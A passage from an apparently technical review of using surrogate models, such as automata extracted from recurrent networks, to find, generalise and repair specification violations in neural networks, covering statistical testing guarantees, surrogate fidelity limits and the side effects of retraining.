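A surrogate can also show how to generalise from one failure to many. In one experiment, the procedure found that a network wrongly accepted the string "abcee". In the extracted automaton, reading "abce" leads back to the starting point, so repeating it does not change how the automaton handles the rest of the string. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore tested the network on "abce" repeated between 1 and 100 times, followed by "e", and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings.

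They called such a pattern a faulty flow and automated the search for it. For each counterexample, the program looks for loops on its path through the automaton, repeats each loop up to 100 times, and tests the resulting strings on the network. If more than 20 of them violate the specification, it reports a faulty flow. It found one for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

This is a sensible way to use an imperfect surrogate, because the automaton's proposed grouping of inputs is checked against the network's own answers. In the other 28 cases, either no loop was available or the network did not repeat the error often enough.

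Faulty flows look promising for retraining, although Khmelnitsky and colleagues did not use them for it. Each flow yields dozens of confirmed failures whose correct label is known, because the specification requires the network to reject them. But all the strings from one flow share a pattern, and such narrow data did little to improve the car detectors described earlier. An engineer would probably have to combine strings from many flows. Valid strings containing the same loops would probably be needed too, because without them the network might learn to reject every string that contains those loops.

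### What a search that finds nothing can guarantee

When the search ends without a counterexample, any guarantee about the network has to come from testing the network. Suppose it violates the specification on a share p of strings. The probability that m random strings all miss these violations is (1 − p)^m, which is at most exp(−pm). To keep this risk below γ, it is enough to test

m = ln(1/γ)/p

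strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both p and γ to 0.0005, which requires about 15,200. The number has to grow with each round of corrections, because every round is another chance to pass by luck. For the network in the first example, which fails on 0.2% of inputs, about 1,500 random tests would reveal at least one failure with 95% probability.

The value of such a guarantee depends on the distribution that the strings come from. In these experiments, each string was a random sequence of letters that ended at a random point. If someone tested an email network with a 38-character alphabet this way, only about one string in two million would end in ".net", so the network could accept every malformed ".net" address and still pass.

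*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), takes the focus on the specification further. Their method learns an automaton only for the strings that the network accepts and the specification forbids, rather than for the network's overall behaviour. It answers each query about a string by checking both conditions directly, so every positive answer is a real violation by the network.

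If the learned automaton accepts any strings, therefore, the network certainly violates the specification, and the method returns actual violations. If it accepts none, the method gives only an upper bound on the probability of a violation, at a chosen confidence level. The automaton models the network's errors rather than its behaviour, so its fidelity on other inputs does not matter. It can still be wrong about strings the learner never queried, so anyone who generates training data from it should also run the new strings through the network.

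Proving that no faults were missed requires a model that overestimates what the network can do, as VESPA's boxes do for trees. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) computes similar ranges for the internal values of a recurrent network. These ranges also widen from step to step, so the method splits them at the steps that most affect the result and repeats the calculation for each part. A successful check is a proof about the network itself, but it covers only small changes to a given input, and each split adds to the running time.

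### Surrogates on unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate that is faithful to the network on familiar data may not be faithful on inputs unlike the training data, which are often the inputs engineers care most about. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this on small transformers that had learned to close nested brackets of 20 types. They simplified the vectors that determine which earlier symbols the network attends to. The simplified networks are not symbolic, but one of the simplification methods, clustering, is also commonly used to extract automata.

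A simplified version that kept only four dimensions of these vectors made almost the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions, so someone who searched it for faults would have found many that the original did not have.

Another simplification forced the network to attend to a single symbol at a time. The simplified version matched the original well except on deeply nested strings, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version was slightly more accurate, so it would have hidden some of the network's faults. A simplified version can therefore be more or less accurate than the original, and its fidelity on familiar strings did not indicate which.

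Friedman and colleagues tested larger networks, trained to complete Java code, on other programming languages and found similar gaps. The gaps were larger for predictions that depend on a precise rule, such as matching brackets, than for those that several nearby clues support. This is discouraging because safety specifications often concern precise rules.

Simplification also loses some features more readily than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned one easy and one hard feature of its inputs. With only the two most prominent dimensions of its internal representation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance. A surrogate built from such a simplification would probably contain many spurious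 faults involving the hard feature.

Two models may produce the same outputs for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines the use of open language models to explain closed ones. It compares how well the models agree on predictions with how well they agree on the way those predictions change when part of the input is removed. Agreement on predictions was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the agreement scores were 0.719 for predictions and 0.168 for the effects of removing single words. Two models can agree well on predictions just because both separate the "yes" questions from the "no" questions.

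These surrogates are not symbolic either, but the result bears on failure rules because such rules are statements about which features matter. A surrogate may correctly predict that a detector will miss a car but be wrong that fog is the cause. Retraining on foggy images would then do little good. Kim and colleagues derived their anchors from a random forest, so it was important that they tested the anchors on new images with the detector itself.

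### Fixes that reach only the surrogate

The simplest fix of this kind is to edit the surrogate. Bastani and colleagues did this by adding a node to their Pong tree, which was enough in their case because they deployed the tree itself.

A surrogate built after retraining can also make a partial repair look complete. Suppose that a leaf of the braking tree covers wet roads at moderate speed, where the specification always requires braking. The network outputs "no brake" for 55% of the inputs in this leaf, and the tree, which can give only one answer per leaf, outputs "no brake" for all of them. After retraining, the network outputs "no brake" for 45% of the inputs. The leaf in the new tree switches to "brake", so the tree now satisfies the specification even though the network still fails on that 45%.

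A loop that stops when the surrogate passes its check could stop at this point. The same leaf can also hide an improvement in the network. If retraining had reduced the failures from 95% to 55%, the tree would not have changed. Measuring a repair therefore requires counting the network's own failures before and after it.

### What else retraining changes

Retraining can introduce new errors. In their comparison of repair methods, You and colleagues measured these errors with the negative flip rate, the share of test inputs that the network classified correctly before the repair and incorrectly after it. For one retraining method, Editable Training, the rate was 12.45% on a set of partly coloured object images. The network had been 65.54% accurate before the repair, so it lost almost a fifth of its correct answers. For FSGMix, which adds altered training images modelled on the failures, the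 rate on the same images was 0.49%.

The flip rate also limits how long a surrogate remains useful. Each such flip changes an output, so even a surrogate with perfect fidelity to the original network would have had a fidelity of at most 87.55% after the first of these repairs. The true figure would be lower, because the repair also corrected some wrong answers. Net accuracy doesn't show these changes because gains and losses cancel. The average relative change in accuracy was +0.17% for methods that adjust or retrain the whole network, −0.50% for methods that alter selected layers, and −1.01% for methods that alter selected neurons.

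Some side effects don't show up in ordinary accuracy. HUDD, the method that clusters failures by heatmap, was in the top statistical group for accuracy, errors corrected and equal treatment of different groups, but it was the only method in the bottom group for resistance to adversarial attacks. On handwritten digits, retraining with HUDD raised the success rate of these attacks by about 7% in relative terms. You et al. found no method that repaired errors well without harming some other property. They tested only image classifiers, so these effects may differ in size for policies or language models.

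### Controls for a retraining study

To show that a surrogate's faults are a good guide for retraining, a study has to compare them with failures found another way. In the first example, the researchers could retrain one copy of the network on 50 confirmed failures from the surrogate and another on 50 failures found by testing random inputs. Both copies should get the same kind of labels, the same number of training steps and several random seeds. König and colleagues' control for VESPA came close, but it replaced the counterexamples with ordinary starts instead of failures found by random testing. It therefore tested whether failures help more than ordinary data, but not whether it matters how they are found.

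Finding 50 failures by random sampling takes about 25,000 runs of the network, while finding 50 with the surrogate takes 250 runs plus the extraction. Comparing equal numbers of failures shows whether the surrogate picks better ones, while comparing at equal computing time shows whether the method is worth using. The method could be worth using even if the surrogate's failures are no better than random ones, because finding ordinary failures quickly is also valuable.

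The researchers then need fresh inputs to test the retrained networks. These should include new failures of the original network, found without the surrogate, because a test set drawn from the surrogate's faults would leave out the 150 it missed. They should also include ordinary inputs that the original network handled correctly, to measure negative flips. Because failures are rare, the researchers would need about 23,500 random inputs for each network to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1% at the 5% significance level.

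After retraining, they should extract a new surrogate with the same settings and run its counterexamples on the retrained network. They should also rerun the old counterexamples, since a fault can disappear from the surrogate while remaining in the network. It would also help to extract a second surrogate from the original network, using different random seeds. If that surrogate lacks a third of the faults found in the first, then a similar drop after retraining is not evidence of a repair.
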